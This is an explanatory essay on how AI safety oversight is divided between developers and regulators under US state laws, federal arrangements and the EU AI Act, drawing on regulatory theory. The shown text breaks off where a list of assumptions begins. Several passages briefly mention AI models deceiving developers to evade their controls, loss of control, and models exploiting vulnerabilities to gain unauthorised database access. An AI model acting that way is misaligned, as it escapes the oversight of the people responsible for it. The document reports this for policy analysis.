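# Delegating AI safety oversight to developers while regulators supervise high-stakes systems

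## What it means to delegate AI safety oversight

AI safety oversight means finding out whether an AI system could cause serious harm and, if it could, limiting, delaying or stopping its release. Governments employ few people who can do this work, while the companies that build the most advanced systems employ many. One response is delegation, in which a public authority lets a developer or another private body do safety work that the authority could do itself, but keeps the power to check that work and take it back. Some proposals also divide oversight by stakes, so that officials concentrate on the systems that could do the most damage and leave the rest largely to the firms.

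### Few officials, many systems

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, now called CAISSI) is the US federal body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent leader in November 2026, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office is larger. Fewer than a third of its staff worked on AI safety in the months before its full powers took effect in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Its compliance and advanced-model risk units together employ 71 people, and about 40 more posts are expected in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended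 at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, as reported in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Public salaries make those posts hard to fill. The AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the top firms can easily earn seven figures, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Better pay would close only part of the gap, because much of the relevant knowledge is specific to one model and stays with the people who trained it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an imbalance in knowledge between the employees who carry out a firm's safety rules and nearly everyone else, including its senior managers and board.

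### Delegation and its neighbours

Under deregulation, no public authority checks the safety work. Under voluntary self-regulation, firms promise to do the work, but nobody can compel them. In September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump called on the biggest AI developers to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News found that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the result. Under direct inspection, by contrast, officials run the tests and read the records themselves.

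CAISI fits none of these neatly. Its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Public officials do some of the testing, but voluntary agreements give them no power to make a developer hand over a model.

Delegation differs from all of these because the authority keeps the power to check the work and the power to take it back. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) wrote in *Responsive Regulation*, a book on how governments can share regulatory work with firms, that "such delegation should be neither wholesale nor unconditional." An authority can hold either power in law without being able to use it. If an agency has legal authority to take testing back but no staff who could run the tests, the arrangement is close to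 a voluntary scheme.

### The tasks that make up safety work

Safety work consists of separate tasks, or safety functions, and an authority can delegate one while keeping another. They arise in roughly this order, though several continue for as long as the model exists:

1. Setting risk limits means deciding in advance which dangers are unacceptable and writing the answer into a safety framework, the developer's rules for testing its models, limiting their risks and deciding on release.
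2. Securing the model means protecting its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, from theft.
3. Testing means finding out what the model can do, including things its makers never intended, and how well its safeguards hold.
4. Deciding on release means comparing the test results with the risk limits and choosing whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.
5. Monitoring use means watching for misuse and for abilities that the tests missed.
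6. Reporting incidents means telling the authorities about critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, that a law requires developers to disclose.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards under which outside experts would examine a model before release. Developers would repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appeared, since users can find ways to enhance a model after its release. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, but they concluded that self-regulation, though an important first step, was unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention.

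### Following the rules and having good rules

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, whether a developer follows its own safety framework, from adequacy, whether that framework is good enough. They counted twelve companies with published frameworks in May 2025. Two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42, had committed to outside reviews of compliance. A developer can pass such a review with a poor framework. For example, a developer that promises to test for one hazard, and does so on time, complies fully even if it ignores others.

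American meat inspection offers a precedent. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry plants to write their own plans for controlling contamination, and it kept inspectors in every plant. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) reports that those inspectors could judge whether a plant carried out its plan but not whether the plan was well designed. The inspectors generally lacked expertise in microbial contamination. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their charge. Judging whether a plan is adequate requires the scarcest expertise, and the department could not do it even with inspectors in every plant.

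### Which systems, and which tasks

A government that divides oversight must decide separately which systems its regulator should review and which safety functions a firm may perform for itself on those systems. The two decisions are easy to confuse because both can leave work to firms. If a rule exempts small developers, no official looks at their systems, whereas if it lets large developers test their own models, the regulator can still review and reject those tests.

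Which systems regulators supervise depends on what "high-stakes" means, and people use the term in two senses. One concerns what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. They say "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows what a model can do. They exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because they think more targeted rules suit those better.

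In the other sense, a system is high-stakes because of what people use it for. A hiring tool may run on a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon and still determine which applicants get an interview. European law assigns the two kinds of risk to different authorities. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on sale (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A product can be high-stakes in both senses, for instance when an employer builds a hiring tool on a frontier model.

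Suppose one firm is about to release a frontier model, another a hiring tool built on a small model, and a third a spam filter. Under voluntary self-regulation, the firms do all the oversight work themselves. Under public examination of dangerous models, officials take over all the work on models with dangerous capabilities and leave the rest to the firms. Under reviewed self-testing, the firms test their own products, and officials judge the results for any product that is high-stakes in either sense.

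| Product | Voluntary self-regulation | Public examination of dangerous models | Reviewed self-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Firm tests, judges adequacy and can stop release | Regulator tests, judges adequacy and can stop release | Firm tests; regulator judges adequacy and can stop release |
| Hiring tool | Firm tests, judges adequacy and can stop release | Firm tests, judges adequacy and can stop release | Firm tests; regulator judges adequacy and can stop release |
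| Spam filter | Firm tests, judges adequacy and can stop release | Firm tests, judges adequacy and can stop release | Firm tests, judges adequacy and can stop release; regulator can audit the work and recall the product |

Moving from public examination to reviewed self-testing gives officials less to do on the frontier model and more on the hiring tool, so neither arrangement is simply stricter. The maker of the spam filter does the safety work in all three columns, but the regulator has power over the filter only under reviewed self-testing, where it can still step in. That is also the only column in which the regulator has delegated the work on the lower tier, the systems outside its direct review.

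### Enforced self-regulation and the enforcement pyramid

The theory behind these arrangements predates the AI debate. John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out its central proposal in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) and developed it with Ian Ayres ten years later. Under this proposal, the government compels each company to write safety rules that fit its own circumstances. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back if they are too lax, and public interest groups may comment. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. The company also sets up an internal inspection group, and government inspectors audit the group's independence and toughness. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator or face criminal liability.

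Ayres and Braithwaite argued that company inspectors often know more and see more than government inspectors. At one Australian drug plant that Braithwaite studied, the American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week at a time. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date. But Ayres and Braithwaite added that more capable firms "are not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively", so they wanted the state to approve the rules and be ready to enforce them. They also treated writing rules, monitoring and punishing as separable, so that a government could delegate one and keep the others. Firms too small to afford an inspection group would stay under direct government inspection. Stakes-based proposals for AI tend to do the reverse, having officials watch the largest developers and leave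 small ones alone.

Under the theory of responsive regulation, a regulator should start gently and escalate when a firm does not cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. They expected a regulator with severe powers in reserve to settle most cases at the base. A regulator with only one drastic sanction is weaker, because firms know it is politically unable to use that sanction except in extreme cases. An AI regulator that could only ban a widely used model outright would have the same problem. The evidence for the theory was suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster with enormous powers that they almost never used, but the authors acknowledged that its data could not show whether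 those agencies achieved more than others.

### Management-based regulation

Coglianese and Lazer asked when a government should require firms to plan for safety instead of prescribing a technology or a result. Prescribing a technology works when firms are similar and change slowly, and prescribing a result works when officials can easily measure it. When neither condition holds, they saw a strong case for making firms analyse their own hazards and write their own controls. Chemical accidents are one example, because they are rare and happen in very different plants. Frontier AI looks like another, since its worst harms are rare or have not yet happened and the technology changes within months.

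The model of the firm's incentives has two steps. The firm first decides whether to plan. Planning costs *C*, and failing to plan brings an expected penalty *P*₁. If the firm plans, it learns *M*, its gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and then decides whether to do so. Not carrying out the plan brings an expected penalty *P*₂, so the firm acts whenever *M* is greater than −*P*₂, meaning that any loss from acting is smaller than the penalty. Without penalties, the firm plans only if the expected gain exceeds *C*, and acts only if *M* is positive.

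Some firms will plan and act for their own benefit, so the regulator does not need to intervene. Others would benefit from acting but do not look for ways to do so, and for them a duty to plan is enough. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals rests on this idea. It requires firms to write plans for using less of these chemicals, but does not require them to follow the plans. Other firms plan willingly but then find that the safe course would cost them money, so the regulator has to enforce the action. Coglianese and Lazer thought the most likely case was a firm with too little reason to do either, in which case the regulator has to enforce both.

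A duty to act on hazards can backfire if firms have no duty to look for them. Suppose planning has a one-in-ten chance of revealing a saving worth $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, and a firm that can plan for less than that will do so. Now add a one-in-ten chance that planning reveals a hazard that the regulator will make the firm fix at a cost of $2 million. Planning now has an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm is better off not doing it. In AI, a law that made developers act on alarming test results without making them test would give them the same incentive not to test.

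### Risk-based regulation

Enforced self-regulation and management-based regulation mainly concern which tasks a firm should perform, while risk-based regulation concerns where officials should spend their time. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) describes how a regulator using this method states its objectives, decides how much risk it will tolerate, scores each firm or activity on the harm it could do and how likely that harm is, and assigns its inspectors accordingly. The British government's Hampton Review of 2005 recommended the method to all regulators, and the government then required them by statute to use it. The method's reputation suffered after the financial crisis of 2007–9, when many people concluded that risk-based supervision had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banks.

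In *When risk-based regulation aims low* (2012), Black and Baldwin pointed out that "low risk" under risk-based regulation means "low priority" for the agency. Small risks can add up, as when thousands of farms each release a little effluent into the same river. They also distinguished activities that could do little harm under any circumstances from those that score low only because someone controls them well. A spam filter is plausibly low-risk in itself. A frontier model with good safeguards might also score low, but the score would be accurate only while the safeguards worked, and a regulator that had moved its inspectors elsewhere would be slow to notice if they failed.

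## How current law divides the work between governments and developers

As of December 2026, US and EU law both leave developers to write most of their own safety rules and run most of their own tests. The two systems differ in who checks that work and what officials can do when they find a problem. The EU can order a dangerous general-purpose model off the market. None of the three American state laws on frontier models gives an official that power, although OpenAI restricted a release in June 2026 at the White House's request.

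Much of this law has not taken effect yet. California's statute and the EU's rules on general-purpose models are in force. New York's and Illinois's statutes take effect on January 1, 2027, and the EU's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring begin in December 2027. The American federal arrangements are voluntary.

### California's published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), deals only with catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving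 expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover a hiring tool that wrongly rejects thousands of applicants.

California's law places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how it sets risk thresholds, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law does not fix the thresholds. As in Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, a developer commits a violation if it breaks its own rules. Braithwaite's model also lets a regulator send lax rules back to the company, but in California no state office approves the framework.

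A developer can also rewrite its framework. It has 30 days to publish a material change and a justification, so the public might learn of a looser risk limit a month after the developer adopted it.

Developers also test their own models. By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the law does not require it to use any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

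Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

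California has few ways to check what developers tell it. It does not inspect them or require audits. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those made reasonably and in good faith. It also protects employees who work on safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The state therefore depends heavily on published documents and on insiders willing to contradict them. It is still working out the details, and Ziosi (2026) expects in *Trust but Verify* that its choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

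Smaller developers have lighter duties. A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million must publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, though it needs no framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing that fine. Developers below the computation threshold have none of these duties. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, which might require new legislation. Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

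### New York and Illinois

Other states have copied California's approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the laws in California, New York and Illinois. When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

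The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a critical safety incident. It leaves out California's whistleblower protections but gives the state more administrative power. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider requiring further reports, including copies of developers' frameworks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

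New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying their share of the new office's costs. This resembles a licence, but under the Act the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office has no power to refuse it because a model is dangerous. The charge may matter more than the statement, because if developers pay the office's running costs, the office may find it easier than CAISI to fund staff, though it will still have to compete with developers for qualified people.

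Illinois has a similar registration rule and the same 72-hour deadline. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, also requires AI developers to submit their safety practices to an independent auditor. No other American jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the audits as one of the law's distinctive features. The audits and Illinois's framework requirement both start on January 1, 2028.

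The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audits will work:

1. Each year, a large developer chooses and pays an auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. The developer gives the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and may forbid copying.
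3. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit is mostly a compliance check. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, and the auditor has to find out whether it did, but nobody has to decide whether the framework's risk limits are low enough. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security information, so the auditor, a private firm, could see evidence about a model that Illinois's emergency agency never sees.

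*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That description fits the statutes, though Illinois's audits go beyond transparency. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep technical limits out of statutes, but a weaker reason to deny an agency the power to reject a poor framework, since the agency could update its judgements as the technology changed.

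### The bill to add state evaluators in California

A California bill would give the state some of the powers that SB 53 left out. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, on December 7, 2026. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes their successors more capable. The state would assign evaluators to oversee large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release.

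The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1, summarised it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that the bill would cover more models by lowering the computation threshold tenfold. California would therefore review more systems and take on more of the safety work for them.

Requiring developers to report on a model before they use it internally could matter as much as the power to shut it down. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to summarise any assessments of those risks for the state. But a developer can start using a model internally without telling the state, and might then use it to help build the next model.

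Congress could override such a state law. Newsweek described a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. As of early December, nobody had formally introduced it.

### Federal access without a licence

The federal government has no equivalent statute. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead created a voluntary process for officials to examine models before release. It was mainly a response to models that can find and exploit software flaws very quickly. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a classified method for deciding which models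 count as "covered frontier models", with the NSA making the final decision. A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed up to 90 days.

The developer still decides whether to release a model. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the provision may "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not mention consequences for developers who decline to take part, which could leave agencies room to create incentives. The administration finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.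 Outsiders therefore had no official text showing what the agencies would test for.

Within the month, the administration went beyond the order and informally held back at least one release. In late June it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI confirmed the restricted launch but said that government vetting should not become the industry's default and that it hoped to make the model widely available within weeks, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). The company also agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

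NBC Palm Springs also reported that the Commerce Department had earlier used an export control order to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The evidence for this is weaker than for the GPT-5.6 restriction, which the developer itself confirmed. If the report is accurate, Anthropic received a legal order rather than an informal request, and the federal government can force a model off the market without an AI-specific law.

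In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. Delaying outside testers might protect American networks in the short run, but it would postpone one of the few independent checks on the models.

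These requests can be made quickly, which helps when a model has unexpected abilities. But developers cannot predict them as they could a published standard, and the public cannot easily tell whether officials apply them consistently. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working out safety measures with companies in secret, and lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". At the same time, technology companies were offering ideas to keep their federal contracts, so they had a commercial reason to comply with requests they could legally refuse.

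The White House has also asked developers to organise their own checks. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord of September 29, 2026, the voluntary pact that Trump had presented as self-policing. It contained four commitments but no dates. On December 3 the White House published deadlines covering four areas, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported:

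- **Internal monitoring:** each company forms a team to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026.
- **External audit:** each company hires an outside auditor by December 31, 2026.
- **Technical safety controls:** each company announces a roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026, and has minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027.
- **Board review:** each company aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027.

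The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish. It may get them into these companies a year before Illinois's law does, which would give the auditors and the companies some practice. But from 2028 Illinois can sue a large developer that skips its audit, while the White House has only a promise to rely on under the accord.

### High-risk uses in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lists eight areas in which certain uses are high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections. The Act sets the basic requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

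Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers assess their own systems in every listed high-risk area except biometrics. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the system's design process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the EU's CE mark on the product. No outsider has to see the evidence first. The maker of a hiring tool would follow this procedure unless it had concluded that its tool was exempt from the high-risk category.

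Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, can require an outside assessment. A provider may assess its own system, a procedure called internal control, only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications issued by the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, must assess the system. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority carries out this outside assessment instead.

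A notified body examines the provider's quality system and documentation, and can look at the training data. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can run its own. Where this route is compulsory, the provider cannot lawfully sell the system without the body's certificate, so an outside organisation can block its release. Products that already fall under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, go through their existing approval procedures, which must now also cover the AI requirements. Whether an outside body takes part depends on the law for that product.

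This division only loosely follows the severity of the harm. An AI system that helps judges interpret facts and law can go on sale after an assessment by its provider alone, while a system that infers people's emotions may need an outside certificate. Once either product is on the market, national authorities can investigate it, demand documents and order the provider to fix, withdraw or recall it. For most high-risk uses, the state leaves the assessment before sale to the provider and keeps the power to intervene afterwards.

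None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the eight listed areas, instead of August 2026, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in already regulated products, instead of August 2027. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

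### General-purpose models in the European Union

The rules on general-purpose models kept their earlier timetable. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU, carry additional duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training computation passes a set amount, and its developer must notify the European Commission within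 two weeks.

Article 55 requires the developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act does not prescribe particular tests or say how much risk is acceptable. A voluntary code of practice adds some detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to give the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. Those that do not sign must show another way that they comply.

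As under California's law, the developer writes the framework, runs the tests and releases the model without waiting for permission. The laws differ in what officials can do next. The AI Office can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

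The AI Office's powers are closer to the pyramid Ayres and Braithwaite proposed than those in any of the American laws. The office can start with a question or a conversation, accept commitments and make them binding, and escalate if the developer does not cooperate. It can also judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, which an Illinois auditor is not required to do. But it may have trouble using all these powers at once, because examining a single frontier model closely could occupy many of its few enforcement staff.

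The table compares the arrangements, with AB 1 included as a proposal.

| Instrument | Who writes the safety rules | Who tests | Who checks | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developer | Developer | Emergency services office reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | Developer |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Developer | Developer | Financial services office reviews incident reports and can add reporting rules; attorney general can sue | Developer |
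| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | Auditor chosen by the developer; emergency agency reviews incident reports; attorney general can sue | Developer |
| California AB 1 (bill) | Developer, under stricter state requirements | Developer | State-assigned evaluators | Developer; emergency services office by emergency order |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 (voluntary) | Developer; NSA decides which models are covered | Developer; federal agencies if the developer gives them access | Federal agencies, with the developer's consent | Developer, though officials have restricted a release by request |
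| White House accord (voluntary) | Developer | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer; board committee | Developer |
| EU high-risk uses under internal control (from December 2, 2027) | EU sets requirements; provider writes procedures | Provider | Provider before sale; national authorities afterwards | Provider before sale; national authorities can order withdrawal |
| EU biometric systems that need outside assessment (from December 2, 2027) | EU sets requirements; provider writes procedures | Provider; the assessing body can run its own tests | Notified body or public authority before sale; national authorities afterwards | Assessing body by refusing a certificate; national authorities can order withdrawal |
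| EU general-purpose models with systemic risk (in force) | EU sets duties; developer writes framework | Developer; AI Office can run its own evaluation | AI Office | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |

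## The case for letting developers do most of the safety work

Defenders of leaving safety work to developers point to the shortage of expertise in government, but they also think developers will do much of the work better. They think firms should design and run the safety practices while officials check the results selectively. They argue that developers know their own systems best, that fixed rules quickly become outdated, that governments can review only a few systems well, and that broad review burdens small firms while adding little safety.

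### Developers' knowledge and the ageing of rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made a careful early statement of this view in *From Principles to Rules*. They point out that frontier developers employ many of the world's leading AI safety researchers, pay them well and can give them unrestricted access to models. Developers have also invented many safety methods. For example, OpenAI developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people prefer. A developer that must meet a safety goal has more reason to look for better or cheaper methods than one that must use a prescribed method.

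RLHF also shows how quickly rules can become outdated. Developers relied on it for several years to make models refuse harmful requests, but later research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A law that required RLHF would have tied developers to the older method. *Starting With Private Sector Commitments* (Center for Data Innovation, 2023) favours voluntary commitments for the same reason. Companies and officials can refine these much faster than legislation, though they can also weaken them faster.

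These premises apply better to some safety functions than to others. Schuett and colleagues think national security officials know more than many developers about protecting model weights, because they have experience with attacks by foreign states. Rules for reporting ordinary software flaws can already be fairly specific, since companies have long paid outsiders to find them. The case for letting developers choose their methods is stronger for preventing misuse, where the best techniques keep changing.

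### Scarce reviewers and small firms

Suppose an agency has 20 examiners, and a close review takes five of them two months. The agency can complete 24 reviews a year. If the law requires it to review 240 products, each gets a tenth of the time, and a frontier model may get no more attention than a spam filter. The agency would do better to concentrate on the 24 most dangerous systems, if it can tell which ones they are.

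Reviews also cost the firms money, which is a heavier burden for smaller ones. If preparing for a review costs $500,000, that is 5% of annual revenue for a firm earning $10 million, but 0.1% for one earning $500 million. Schuett and colleagues would therefore apply close oversight only to frontier developers and use a lighter approach for the vast majority of AI systems, whose risks are smaller and better understood. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, suggested a similar division in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, with an industry-backed standards body under federal oversight for frontier models and adapted existing laws for widely used applications.

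The saving is worthwhile only if the exempt systems are less dangerous. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that training computation, the usual dividing line, is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is only a proxy for risk. They treat it as a first filter. Developers above the line assess their models' risks in detail, and the results determine their further duties. A small developer with an unexpectedly dangerous model below the line would escape both the assessment and the further duties.

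### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of AI scholars wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, set out a version of this approach, recommending "trust but verify" as the basis for regulation. It found "systemic opacity in key areas" of AI development and called for independent assessment of models' potential harms, as Swift (2025) reported in *California AI report urges 'trust-but-verify' rules for most powerful models*.

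The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer wrote with Ziosi and eleven others, applies the idea to California's SB 53. Developers hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design and carry out their own risk management. It also trusts them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify what developers say about the risks and about how well their precautions work, and verifying that a precaution works takes more than a compliance check.

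Ziosi and colleagues say the shortage of evidence about risk creates a dilemma for lawmakers. If they act too early, they may entrench policies that do not work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets lawmakers act now while collecting evidence for better rules later.

But the developer chooses most of the tests, so it largely determines what evidence the state receives. Waiting has also become riskier. The Carnegie report notes that by November 2026, models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

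The Carnegie paper does not treat SB 53 as sufficient. It recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. SB 53 provides for neither inspections nor compulsory audits, so the state currently relies much more on trusting developers than on checking their claims.

### Principles first, detailed rules later

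Schuett and colleagues compare two kinds of legal duty: rules, which prescribe particular behaviour, such as testing a model under a named protocol, and principles, which set a goal, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Rules give firms more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they can encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new technology but cost more to enforce, since officials must judge whether each firm's method is good enough.

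They recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as best practices emerge. Meanwhile, governments should oversee frontier developers closely and urgently build their own expertise. Regulators would have investigative powers and wide discretion to correct a developer's practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. Independent organisations would test models and check whether developers had followed their safety policies.

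This approach is much stricter than self-regulation, which Schuett and colleagues reject. They argue that competition pushes developers to spend too little on safety and that a disaster could cause more damage than a developer could pay for. They also think democratic governments should have a say in a technology that may transform society.

Their recommendations depend on seven assumptions, which have held up unevenly since 2024:

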